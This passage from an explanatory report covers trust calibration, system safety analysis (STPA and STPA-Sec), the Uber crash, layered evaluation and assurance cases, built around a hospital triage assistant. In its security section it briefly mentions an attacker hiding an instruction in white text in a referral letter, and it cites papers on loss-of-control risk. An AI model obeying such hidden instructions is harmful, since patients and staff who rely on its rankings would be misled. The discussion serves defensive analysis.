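If she overrides a random fifth of cases, she follows the assistant in 80% of cases and is right in 90% of those. She judges the other 20% herself and is right in 80% of those:

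0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%

If she overrides it exactly when it is wrong, she keeps its correct answers, which are 90% of cases, and corrects 80% of its errors, which adds another 8%.

A nurse who distrusts the assistant a little in every case therefore does worse than one who follows it blindly. Overriding helps only if the assistant's error rate in the cases she picks is above her own 20%, which is twice the assistant's average. She doesn't have to pick perfectly. If she overrides the assistant for 10 patients in 100 and it is wrong about five of them, she makes the right decision for 93 of the 100.

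These figures hold only if the nurse's errors are independent of the assistant's. If the assistant's mistakes are mostly hard cases in which the nurse is right only 40% of the time, overriding it exactly when it is wrong would give 94% accuracy instead of 98%. The table also counts all errors equally, although some triage errors are more harmful than others.

Resolution, another concept in Lee and See's model, is how much trust changes when the system's abilities change. If an update reduces the assistant's accuracy from 90% to 70%, a nurse who keeps following it will do worse than she would alone. She needs to find out about the change, but she may not see enough patients in one night to notice it.

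Specificity is how closely trust depends on the particular task or situation. Suppose an assistant is right for 95% of adults and 70% of children, and a fifth of the patients are children. A nurse who always follows it will be right for 90% of patients. If she follows it for adults but judges the children herself, with her usual accuracy of 80%, she will be right for 92%. A single figure for how much nurses trust the assistant would not show whether they trust it more for adults than for children.

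### How researchers define and measure trust

Baltes and colleagues found that software engineering researchers rarely define trust. They searched 2,670 papers from the field's leading journals and conferences, published from 2022 to 2024, and found 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. They also compared highly ranked search results across disciplines. Only one of 13 software engineering papers used Mayer and colleagues' definition, while 20 of 24 information systems papers drew on an established model of trust. The gap is wide, although these samples are small and depend on a search engine's ranking.

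Some researchers, including employees of companies that sell AI coding tools, measured trust by how often programmers accept an AI assistant's code suggestions. Baltes and colleagues object that programmers may accept suggestions for other reasons, such as lack of time. Many programmers say they distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway.

The acceptance rate also doesn't measure whether people accept the right suggestions. Suppose two nurses each follow the triage assistant in 90% of cases. One overrides it exactly when it is wrong and makes the correct decision 98% of the time, while the other overrides it at random and is correct 89% of the time. A vendor that measured trust by acceptance would give both nurses the same score and a higher one to a nurse who never checked anything.

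Developers often add explanations to AI systems to increase trust, but according to Baltes and colleagues, studies show that explanations don't do so consistently and in many cases reduce it. Lower trust can be a good result, because an explanation that reveals a mistake should make people trust the system less. It is worse if people trust a system merely because it appears to explain itself.

Suppose the hospital tries two ways of explaining the rankings: a fluent paragraph and a short list of the symptoms the assistant used. Nurses accept 95% of the assistant's correct answers with either explanation, but they accept 90% of its wrong answers with the paragraph and only 40% with the list. Under the earlier assumptions, about 90% of nurses' decisions are correct with the paragraph and 94% with the list. The paragraph has the higher acceptance rate, so a hospital that measured only acceptance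 would choose the less useful explanation. A good experiment has to measure acceptance of correct and incorrect answers separately and include a group that receives no explanation. The same test would show whether nurses benefit from seeing the assistant's confidence in its answers.

Research on trustworthiness has similar problems. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found seven main conceptions of trustworthiness, with emphases ranging from transparency to audits to how human a system seems. Transparency was a dimension of trustworthiness in 21 papers, but security in only four and safety in three. A hospital could therefore buy a system that meets a published standard of trustworthiness without learning much about whether it endangers patients.

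Mehrotra and colleagues also criticise the field for confusing measures of trust with measures of trustworthiness. Questionnaires and agreement with an AI system's answers show how people respond to the system, while accuracy tests show something about the system itself. Both are useful, but neither can replace the other. In 34 of the 43 papers, the researchers did not explicitly check whether the system had the qualities in question, either by testing it against stated requirements or by observing it in real use.

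Opinion polls are even harder to interpret. Isaac cites a report in which 73% of consumers worldwide said they trust AI-generated content. Some may have meant that the content is usually accurate, and others that they see no reason to worry about it.

Translation also makes trust harder to measure. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) notes that the Yoruba word commonly used for trust, *gbekele*, means dependability, while the Tswana word *tshepa* means an expectation that others will behave responsibly. A trust questionnaire might therefore measure something close to reliance in Yoruba and something closer to a normative expectation in Tswana.

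Amugongo and colleagues surveyed 157 people from 25 African countries who work with or study AI. Many described trust in terms of relationships within a community. In one African philosophical tradition they discuss, trust makes both parties vulnerable, and the person who trusts needs to believe in the other's intentions more than in their proven ability. By that standard, an AI system would be even less suitable to trust, since it has nothing to lose. Most respondents had links to workshops on trust and AI, and 90% had university degrees, so the survey is better evidence that ideas of trust vary than of what most Africans think.

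### The case for healthy distrust

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that distrust of an AI system is sometimes justified even when the system meets every technical requirement, although companies and governments usually treat distrust as a problem to overcome. In the paper's main example, a health insurer uses an AI system's predictions of people's illnesses to raise premiums or refuse cover. Independent agencies have certified the system, but a customer still has reason to distrust it whether or not it overestimates her risk, because the insurer would profit if it did.

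Hardin's account explains the customer's distrust better than calibration does, since the insurer's interests conflict with hers. Calibration doesn't capture this kind of distrust because she objects to what the insurer does with the predictions. Similarly, if the hospital's managers began to use the rankings to turn away patients who can't pay, those patients would have good reason to distrust the assistant, and a higher accuracy rate would not reassure them.

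Paaßen and colleagues also argue that people can trust and distrust the same system at once. In their example, a person trusts a system to do what its developers trained it to do and distrusts it with anything else. A nurse can similarly trust the assistant with adults and distrust it with children. The trust and distrust concern different matters, so these examples are consistent with the common philosophical view that nobody can trust and distrust someone about the same matter.

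According to Paaßen and colleagues, psychologists have found that people in a distrustful state of mind did better than trusting people in unusual situations, where routine strategies work less well, but were also more likely to reject correct information. A suspicious nurse might therefore be the first to notice that a faulty update has scrambled the rankings, but might also make more mistakes than her colleagues on ordinary nights, when the rankings are correct.

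One objection is that distrust stops people from using helpful systems. If distrust led every nurse to override the assistant in a random fifth of cases, 2,000 more of the network's 100,000 patients would get the wrong level of urgency each year. Paaßen and colleagues reply that some delay is worthwhile, because people need time to understand a new use of AI and decide whether they want it. Their argument is convincing before a hospital installs an assistant, when managers can still change or abandon the plan, but it is a weaker reason for a nurse to override a particular ranking.

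Healthy distrust is also hard to identify. Paaßen and colleagues include both vague unease and reasoned objections in it, and they point out that people who distrust one thing always have to trust another. A nurse who doubts a ranking trusts her own experience. A patient who refuses to let the assistant assess her may be trusting a false rumour or an accurate news report about biased software. The idea of healthy distrust gives the hospital a reason to listen to both the nurse and the patient, but the hospital has to investigate their claims to tell whose distrust is healthy.

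Many people can't act on their distrust. Paaßen and colleagues use a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who called possible damage a "risk" if it might result from a person's own decision and a "danger" if it comes from outside. The managers who install the assistant therefore take a risk, while the patients face a danger. For Luhmann, only those who take a risk can trust, so it makes little sense to ask the patients to trust the assistant.

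A danger can become a risk when people gain a way to avoid it. In Luhmann's example, once umbrellas are easily available, anyone who leaves home without one risks getting wet. The hospital could give patients a similar choice by letting anyone in the waiting room ask a nurse to check their ranking. At the hospital that cut its night shift, this would help only if managers also put a nurse on duty to do the checks.

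## Analysing the organisation around the model

If a hospital assigns a nurse to check the triage model's rankings at night, fewer patients may die even though the model has not changed. Safety engineers who study whole systems would expect this, because they regard safety as an emergent property, which arises from how a system's parts interact and cannot be measured by examining one part.

### Why sound parts can make an unsafe system

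Engineers have long handled complexity by dividing a system into parts, analysing each part and combining the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, and do not affect each other through feedback loops. Weight meets these conditions, so adding the weights of a machine's parts gives the weight of the machine. A nurse's error rate may not meet them, because she may check less carefully if the assistant is usually right. Testing her alone would then reveal little about errors at the triage desk.

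Two examples in the handbook involve no broken part. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Engineers expected the sensors to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. In Washington State, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the devices disabled them all, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks arrived.

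The argument for treating safety as emergent has three steps:

1. Whether a part causes harm depends on what the other parts do.
2. The same part can therefore belong to a safe system and to an unsafe one, like the triage model in the hospital with half-hourly checks and in the hospital that cut its night shift.
3. So tests of that part alone cannot establish that a system is safe.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this analysis to software that predicts crime. Someone who examines only the model will miss a feedback loop that can remain after developers correct bias in its output. Police may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol too heavily, and developers may train the next model on those arrests.

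Good test results therefore cannot prove a system safe, but bad results can still be strong evidence of danger. An assistant that ranked patients at random would endanger them in almost any hospital. A model that gives anyone instructions for making a nerve agent is dangerous in almost any setting, especially if its developer has published its parameters, because users can then run it without any controls. *Unsafe at any AUC* partly agrees, calling tests of components necessary but insufficient. Model tests also predict harm better when the surroundings vary little. If every hospital had the same staffing and procedures, the more accurate of two assistants would usually be safer.

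### STPA on the triage desk

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangers that arise from interactions between a system's parts as well as within the parts themselves. It treats safety as a control problem, in which people and software give instructions, receive feedback, and have to keep the system out of dangerous states.

The analysts begin by asking the people with a stake in the system which **losses** they find unacceptable. They then list the **hazards**. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are as bad as they can be. For the hospital, a short list might be:

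- Loss 1: a patient dies or suffers injury because treatment comes too late.
- Loss 2: patients' private records leak.
- Hazard 1: an urgent patient waits longer than her condition allows (leads to loss 1).
- Hazard 2: someone without permission can read patients' records (leads to loss 2).

This meaning of "hazard" is narrower than the usual one. A low ranking that nobody checks is a hazard in the ordinary sense, but in STPA it is one possible cause of hazard 1. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who name a component this early may overlook other causes. For example, an urgent patient may also wait too long because the hospital has lost her record. The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "urgent patients must not wait longer than their condition allows". As a fallback, they can add that somebody must notice and treat any patient who does wait too long.

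In the second step, the analysts draw the **control structure**, which shows who directs whom and what feedback they get in return. The table gives a simple version.

| Controller | What it controls, and how | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Nurses, through staffing and rules | How many urgent patients staff miss, by time of day |
| Vendor | The assistant, through updates | Wrong rankings at each hospital |
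| Nurse | Patients' treatment, through the order she chooses | Patients' condition, and the ranking |

Each controller relies on a process model, a picture of the state of whatever it controls, and may give dangerous instructions if that picture is wrong. Drawing the structure can be enough to reveal a problem. If the managers who cut the night shift received figures on waiting times but none on missed patients, they lacked the feedback they needed to set staffing safely.

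The assistant's place in the structure depends on the hospital's rules. If nurses may depart from the ranking, the ranking is information for them. If they must follow it, the assistant controls the nurses, and the analysts should examine its rankings as instructions.

The third step is to ask when each instruction or action would be dangerous. STPA has four categories of **unsafe control action**, shown here for two actions at the triage desk.

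| Kind | A nurse re-examines the waiting room | The vendor installs an update |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | Nobody does a round while an urgent patient is low on the list | The vendor leaves a known fault in place while hospitals are using the model |
| Done | The nurse starts a round while a patient beside her needs resuscitation | The vendor installs a version that misreads children's records while the hospital is treating children |
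| Done too early, too late or in the wrong order | The first round comes four hours after the woman with sepsis arrives | The update introduces new urgency levels before staff have learned them |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The nurse ends her rounds at midnight while patients are still waiting | Does not apply, because an update is a single act |

The analysts have to state the circumstances in every entry, because few actions are dangerous in themselves. They must also keep an entry when a safeguard exists. The faulty update stays in even if a nurse would be expected to notice it, because in the worst case she would miss it.

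Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds provably complete. This is plausible, because an instruction is either given or not, and if given it has a content, a time and perhaps a duration. But analysts may still miss some of the circumstances in which an instruction is dangerous. Kaplan and Garrick's lists of scenarios have the same weakness.

The fourth step explains how the losses could come about. Some **scenarios** describe why a controller would act dangerously, and others describe a correct instruction that nobody carries out. The missing night round could have at least three explanations:

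- Managers remove the night nurse because they believe the assistant finds every urgent patient.
- Managers schedule a nurse, but another ward calls her away.
- The nurse skips the round because the screen shows old readings as if they were current, so everyone low on the list appears stable.

Only the scenario with the old readings involves a software flaw. Each scenario suggests a requirement. Managers need monthly figures on missed patients, other wards must not borrow the triage nurse without sending a replacement, and the screen must show the time of every reading.

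Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it to study how people might lose control of such models. The paper includes the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match the model's actual capabilities. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes the method as promising for AI because it can reveal risky scenarios that are not obvious.

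Trained models also make the analysis harder. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), STPA's steps map clearly onto parts that engineers build, but analysts must reinterpret them for controllers that learned their behaviour in training. An engineer can read the rules in ordinary braking software and look for conditions that produce a wrong command, but she usually can't do this with a neural network. At the triage desk, STPA can therefore identify which ranking errors would be dangerous, but the hospital must still test the model to learn which of those errors the model makes.

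### The same steps with an attacker

STPA-Sec, the security version, uses the same losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe control actions, and differs only in the fourth step, where analysts add deliberate causes. For example, someone might report a false emergency to draw the nurse away, so that the night round doesn't happen. An extortionist might alter the stored readings so that a dying patient looks stable. A rule that nurses take fresh readings from a sample of low-ranked patients would help here, as it would in the similar scenario with old readings.

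Security specialists often start with possible attackers and their methods, which a hospital can neither list fully nor control. STPA-Sec starts with the losses the hospital considers unacceptable, which is a much shorter list. It also covers the nurse who pastes patients' records into a public chatbot, the hardest case for definitions of security that require intent, because the leak is a loss whether or not anyone meant harm. Presentation slides from INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, even define safety as the absence of losses, including intentional ones, which makes security part of safety.

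Assuming the worst case suits security well because it keeps analysts from dismissing a one-in-a-million pattern in the records that an attacker could trigger every night. But the fourth step depends on someone who knows how attackers work. A team of nurses and managers would probably not think of an instruction hidden in white text in a referral letter.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reanalysed the crash using 48 public reports from federal investigators, Uber and journalists. They allow a detailed reconstruction of the last seconds:

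- **5.6 seconds before impact**, the system detected Herzberg. It kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each switch it lost the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path.
- **1.5 seconds before**, it classified her as "other", treated her as a stationary object and changed course only slightly.
- **1.2 seconds before**, it classified her as a bicycle and recognised an emergency. A function meant to prevent needless braking then delayed any response for one second.
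- **0.2 seconds before**, the delay ended and an alarm sounded. The system did not brake hard, because its designers had ruled out emergency braking when a crash was imminent and expected the operator to step in.
- **0.7 seconds after**, the operator braked.

The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour, so it covered about 17 metres during the one-second delay. Police calculated that Herzberg would have got clear if she had had time to walk just 64 centimetres further. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but this was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

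The operator had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and her phone was streaming a television show. Dobbe reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, identified her role as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate protection against complacency. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had no system for checking that operators were paying attention, and staff who saw a danger could not halt the tests.

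Macrae groups the sources of failure into five kinds: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people know and fail to know) and cultural. The table sorts some of his findings by whether engineers could have discovered them by testing the parts separately.

| Source | What went wrong | Would a component test have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical part | The system did not expect pedestrians to cross outside a crossing | Yes, if the test included one |
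| Interaction of parts | Lost movement data, the one-second delay and the limit on braking combined | Probably not, since the delay and the limit worked as designed |
| Human | The operator was not watching the road | No |
| Organisation | Uber removed the second operator and did not monitor the first | No |
| Regulation | Arizona did not monitor the safety of the tests | No |

The crash is strong evidence that component tests are not enough, but they can still be useful. A track test with a pedestrian crossing in the dark might have exposed the technical chain of events, but Uber did not require new software to pass a defined set of track tests before it went onto public roads. Macrae studied a single accident with the benefit of hindsight, and he calls his framework provisional.

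The crash also shows that a human supervisor can be a weak barrier. Uber's cars had driven this circuit about 50,000 times, and people who watch a mostly reliable machine tend to lose concentration. *Unsafe at any AUC* notes that the operator faced a charge of negligent homicide, and describes her as a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when a whole system fails. A nurse could be in the same position if her hospital names her as the safeguard against wrong rankings but gives her 40 patients and no warning when a ranking is doubtful.

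### Evaluating a system at three layers

AI developers mostly test models in isolation. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed three layers of evaluation that progressively add context:

- **Capability** covers what the AI system and its technical parts do on their own. The vendor could have the triage assistant rank 10,000 past patients.
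- **Human interaction** covers what happens when people use the system. The hospital could have nurses sort the same patients with the ranking in front of them, both on a quiet morning and near the end of a night shift.
- **Systemic impact** covers effects on institutions, the economy, society and the environment. The network could track deaths, staffing and nurses' skills for several years after it installs the assistant.

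Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind use misinformation as an example. A capability test can show how often a model makes false statements. Whether people believe them depends partly on who uses the model and whether the application labels its output. Any wider loss of trust in the media depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient", and stress that evaluators can work on all three layers at once.

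Evidence is harder to collect when the analysis covers more of the context around the model. A vendor can run a capability test in an afternoon, but only hospitals can observe how their own staff respond, and systemic effects may take years to appear and have many causes. The English study of sepsis alerts had this difficulty with systemic effects. Developers therefore have a practical reason to concentrate on capability tests, but the difficulty of collecting other evidence doesn't make those tests better at predicting what happens in a ward.

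Later researchers have taken up the three layers. For example, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among the people who label data for language models, presents them as a framework for evaluating safety. Such uses are not evidence that companies now test at every layer.

Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) describe a related approach for aviation in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*. They rate a design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in each of ten areas, including safety, security, human factors and liability, and repeat the assessment as the design matures. They tried it on an AI tool that helps air traffic controllers put aircraft in sequence. The tool was still in development, so the findings are qualitative. The framework excludes generative AI, the kind of system Weidinger and colleagues had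 in mind.

### Putting the organisation into the risk formula

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin added their factor for socio-technical alignment, STA, because they wanted the organisation to appear in the calculation of risk itself. They had searched standards, textbooks and recent papers and found no risk formula with an explicit term for how people, technology and organisation fit together. One textbook came fairly close. For each hazardous event, it multiplies four factors and then adds up the results:

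risk = sum of (probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability)

Flehmig and colleagues object that this still leaves the fit implicit. In their formula, STA can reduce the risk only if the technical, human and organisational scores are all good. It therefore could not reduce the risk of an excellent model with untrained operators.

In Flehmig and colleagues' ship-fuelling case study, the AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. They did not calculate STA, either with or without the monitoring software. They argue instead that the software could raise the risk if it confuses the operators, and they say that the case study is not a formal validation.

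An example with numbers shows how the effect could arise. Suppose monitoring raises the share of dangerous leaks that the AI system predicts from 90% to 95%, but additional alarms lower the share of predictions on which operators act in time from 90% to 80%. The share of leaks with an early response then falls:

- without monitoring: 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%
- with monitoring: 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%

The calculation uses only ordinary probabilities, so an analyst can include the operators without STA. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional formula can capture such effects indirectly, but they think analysts may neglect them. That concern is a good reason to require an estimate of how operators will respond, but a weaker reason to add a new multiplier.

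### Eliminating losses or bounding their probability

Analysts who agree to study the whole organisation can still disagree about when it is safe enough. *Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July, argues that safety means eliminating losses rather than keeping their probability below a tolerable limit. A safety claim then states that the system avoids those losses in every foreseen state of the system and its surroundings. No number of successes can prove this claim, but one counterexample refutes it. The paper treats tolerable limits as part of risk management, and warns that they can make a harm look acceptable when the real reason for tolerating it is financial.

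In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) are also concerned with whole systems, but they keep the idea of a tolerable limit on risk. They write about automated driving, where failures can arise from interactions between technology, drivers, companies and regulators. Because this environment is open, they argue, some unknown conditions that trigger failures will inevitably remain. They therefore look for an acceptable level of remaining risk, and want systems that can also absorb unforeseen events.

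The case for elimination is strongest where a design change removes a danger outright. If the hospital blocks the assistant from sending patients home, nobody has to estimate how often it would send home the wrong patient. This is an advantage because such estimates are often poor. Leveson considers the relevant probabilities unknowable, and the chance of a faulty update is a good example.

Elimination becomes much harder when safety depends on limited resources. Suppose one nurse can re-examine 20 patients every half hour. On most nights no more than 20 people are waiting, on a bad night there are 40, and after a train crash there could be 200. To keep the half-hourly round in all three foreseen states, the hospital would need ten nurses on duty every night. Managers who schedule two and keep a list of staff to call in have implicitly set a limit on probability, because they have judged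 that a train crash is rare enough to accept some delay.

A hospital also has to choose between imperfect options, since design A, design B and a triage desk without AI would all lose some patients. STPA has a related gap, because it ranks scenarios by the losses they lead to and not by how likely they are. A hospital that has found 60 ways to miss an urgent patient and can afford to fix only 20 needs some idea of which happen most often.

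*Unsafe at any AUC* itself describes a limit that works well. Large technology companies give each online service an "error budget", an amount of failure they will tolerate. When a service exceeds its budget, the company delays new features. The paper classes this as risk management because it accepts some failure, and attributes its success to leaders who commit to the rule before they are under pressure to break it. The hospital network could similarly agree to stop all updates whenever a monthly review finds more than two missed patients. Elimination is the better instruction for designers, but managers deciding whether to keep a service running need a limit like this.

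### Cost and repeatability

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some trials, the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA identified its cause. Blind trials like these are a good form of evidence, but Leveson and Thomas teach the method themselves, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops devoted to it.

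Part of the saving may come from using STPA early. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends addressing safety early in the design process because late changes are expensive. Other methods that engineers can use early would have the same advantage, so this is only a partial argument for STPA. For a hospital, the main cost is probably the time of nurses, managers and the vendor's engineers, who each know different parts of the control structure.

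There is less reason to be confident that two teams would reach the same results. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. This suggests that the scenarios depend a good deal on who writes them. *Unsafe at any AUC* treats it as an open question whether the approach needs changes for AI systems, and warns that people may mistake a completed analysis for proof of safety. Analysts may have missed something even if years pass without an accident to reveal it.

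A hospital could measure repeatability by having two teams analyse the triage desk separately. Suppose Team 1 finds 40 scenarios, Team 2 finds 50, and 25 are on both lists. Team 2 has then found 25 of Team 1's 40 scenarios, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all the scenarios that exist, the total is about:

50 / 0.625 = 80

The two lists together contain 65 different scenarios, so roughly 15 are still missing. The number missing is probably higher, because both teams tend to notice the obvious scenarios and overlook the same obscure ones.

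## Assurance cases: arguing that a system is safe and secure enough

The hospital's managers have to decide whether to use the assistant, even though about 15 ways of missing an urgent patient may remain undiscovered after two teams have analysed the triage desk. An assurance case can help them decide, by giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case.

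The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how other British industries followed after disasters of their own. The latest is high-rise housing, where the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. In these industries, regulators set a goal and companies must show how they meet it. This suits fast-changing technology, because detailed rules soon go out of date.

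### The parts of a case

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the main building blocks:

- Claims state that something has a property, such as "The train is safe".
- Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts that bear on a claim.
- Arguments explain why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim.
- Side claims give the assumptions and justifications on which an argument rests.
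- Defeaters are doubts and objections that may undermine any of the other parts.

The top claim for the triage assistant could be that it is acceptably safe and secure for ranking adult emergency patients. Suppose the hospital takes "acceptably safe and secure" to mean that at most 1 patient in 10,000 is harmed because of a ranking. Three sub-claims support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
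|---|---|---|
| The model ranks at most 3 urgent patients in 10,000 too low | It made no such error on 10,000 past patients | Future patients resemble past ones |
| Nurses notice at least two-thirds of these patients in time | On half-hourly rounds, nurses noticed 54 of 60 actors who played patients getting worse | Rounds take place day and night |
| Attacks and faulty updates add almost no harm | Hired hackers failed to change a ranking, and one hospital tries each update first | New attacks will not get past the same defences |

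If nurses overlook at most one of every 3 such patients per 10,000, and attacks and updates add almost no harm, then at most 1 patient in 10,000 comes to harm. The argument also needs a side claim that the three sub-claims cover every important source of harm, and the estimated 15 or so undiscovered scenarios are evidence against that claim.

Managers who read the case can see how much risk they would be accepting and where their knowledge is limited. This helps them calibrate their trust in the assistant.

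One defeater is that nobody does the rounds at night, as in the hospital that cut its night shift. If a quarter of patients arrive at night and nobody catches the model's errors during those hours, the rate of harm rises from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000. The hospital could use its rosters to show that the defeater is false, remove it by hiring a nurse, or limit the claim to daytime. Otherwise, the managers have to accept the higher risk openly or switch off the assistant at night.

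Writers sometimes leave out the argument and put the evidence directly under the claim, so readers have to guess why the evidence is supposed to support it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published template for doing this with the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

### Searching for defeaters

People who write an assurance case usually want somebody to approve their system, so they may notice mainly the evidence in its favour. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed *Assurance 2.0* (2020) to counter this confirmation bias. It requires writers to search for defeaters and record each one with its answer. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the method's three perspectives. The positive perspective covers reasons to believe the claim, the negative one covers defeaters that the writers try to resolve, and the residual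 one covers doubts that remain and that somebody has to accept. One of the defeaters in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is that personal bias may have affected the case.

Some engineers measure confidence in an assurance case by counting defeaters. A case with nine of its ten known defeaters resolved scores 9|10. The score doesn't show whether the unresolved defeater is trivial or fatal. A careless team that finds only five defeaters and resolves them all gets a perfect score, while a thorough team that finds 50 and resolves 45 does not. The count is more useful for tracking unfinished work than for comparing systems.

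Outsiders are likely to find defeaters that the developers overlook. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws. At the hospital, the nurses' union would be a good challenger, since it would probably notice sooner than the vendor that a night nurse was missing.

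### The BIG argument

The case for the triage assistant does not cover whether some patients bear more of the risk than others. Habli and colleagues propose a template that includes such questions and call it balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). It is balanced because the writers of a case weigh safety against other ethical values, integrated because they link ethical and social claims to technical ones, and grounded because they keep established practices such as hazard analysis.

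The template has four parts, from the top down:

1. **The ethics argument** has to show that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. It uses four principles from medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and justice), with transparency in support. Writers must show, for instance, that no group bears risks without getting any benefit.
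2. **The system argument** has to show that the whole system is safe enough throughout its life, both within and outside its intended conditions. Writers identify hazards and turn them into safety requirements. Staffing and nurses' overreliance on the assistant belong here.
3. **The purpose-specific model argument** has to show that a model trained for one task meets its share of those requirements. It covers the model's data, training, testing and deployment.
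4. **The general-purpose model argument** has to show, for each dangerous capability, that the model lacks it or that controls prevent unacceptable outcomes.

The ethics argument rests on one or more system arguments, and each of those rests on model arguments of either kind. If a specialised model builds on a general-purpose one, writers can link the two models' arguments.

Suppose again that the assistant misses urgent patients from one ethnic group more often than those from other groups. The top-level claim of a fair distribution would lead to a system requirement that no group's miss rate exceeds a set limit. The model's developers would then have to collect enough records from each group and test the model on each separately. The links also work upwards, so if the model fails the test for that group, the managers have to reconsider the ethics argument.

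Habli and colleagues describe a real case in which a clinical hazard changed how developers trained a model. The model recommended doses of drugs that raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis, and sudden changes in these doses can cause serious harm. It recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while doctors had made one in 3% of the same cases. The developers gave the model information about relative dose changes and added a penalty to its loss function for every change above a limit. After retraining, the model recommended a large change in 8% of cases. This is good evidence that developers can use a known hazard to guide training, but 8% is still nearly three times the doctors' share, and the comparison doesn't show whether patients would do better.

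The template is less developed at its top level and for general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods turn ethical principles into concrete requirements, and that research on safety arguments for the most advanced models is at an early stage. Their examples come from different systems, including a robot that helps people dress and a satellite that detects wildfires, so none shows a complete case. They call for case studies on actual AI systems.

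### Doubt about the argument itself

Suppose that an assurance case puts the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 for each patient. This figure is correct only if the argument is sound. If managers think there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and that the chance of failure would then be 1 in 100, the overall chance is:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

This is about 6 in 10,000, six times the headline figure. The expected number of failures across the network is about 60 a year instead of 10, and 84% of that number comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

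The idea comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who were concerned with global catastrophes. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report on a risk provides only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X given that the report's argument is sound (A). Suppose a report puts that probability at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if so, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts, and mentions a speaker who gave probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human argument is reliable enough to justify.

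The formula can also show where extra effort would help most.

| Change at the triage desk | Overall chance of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 in 10,000 |
| A tenfold reduction in failures if the argument is sound | 5.1 in 10,000 |
| Half the chance of a flaw in the argument | 3.5 in 10,000 |
| A second, independent argument with its own 5% chance of a flaw | 1.2 in 10,000 |

An auditor who checks the argument could therefore do more for patients than engineers who improve the model. But a second argument helps this much only if its flaws are independent of the first one's. If both rely on the vendor's test data, they could easily fail together, so a year of reviewed cases from the network's own hospitals would be a better basis for the second.

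To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model of the situation and its calculations. At the triage desk, the theory might be that past errors predict future ones. One assumption in the model might be that nurses notice the patients the assistant misses as readily as they noticed the actors. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model 97% and the calculations 99%, the argument has about a 95% chance of being sound. Simple mistakes matter too, since studies suggest that 1–2% of hospital drug doses are wrong.

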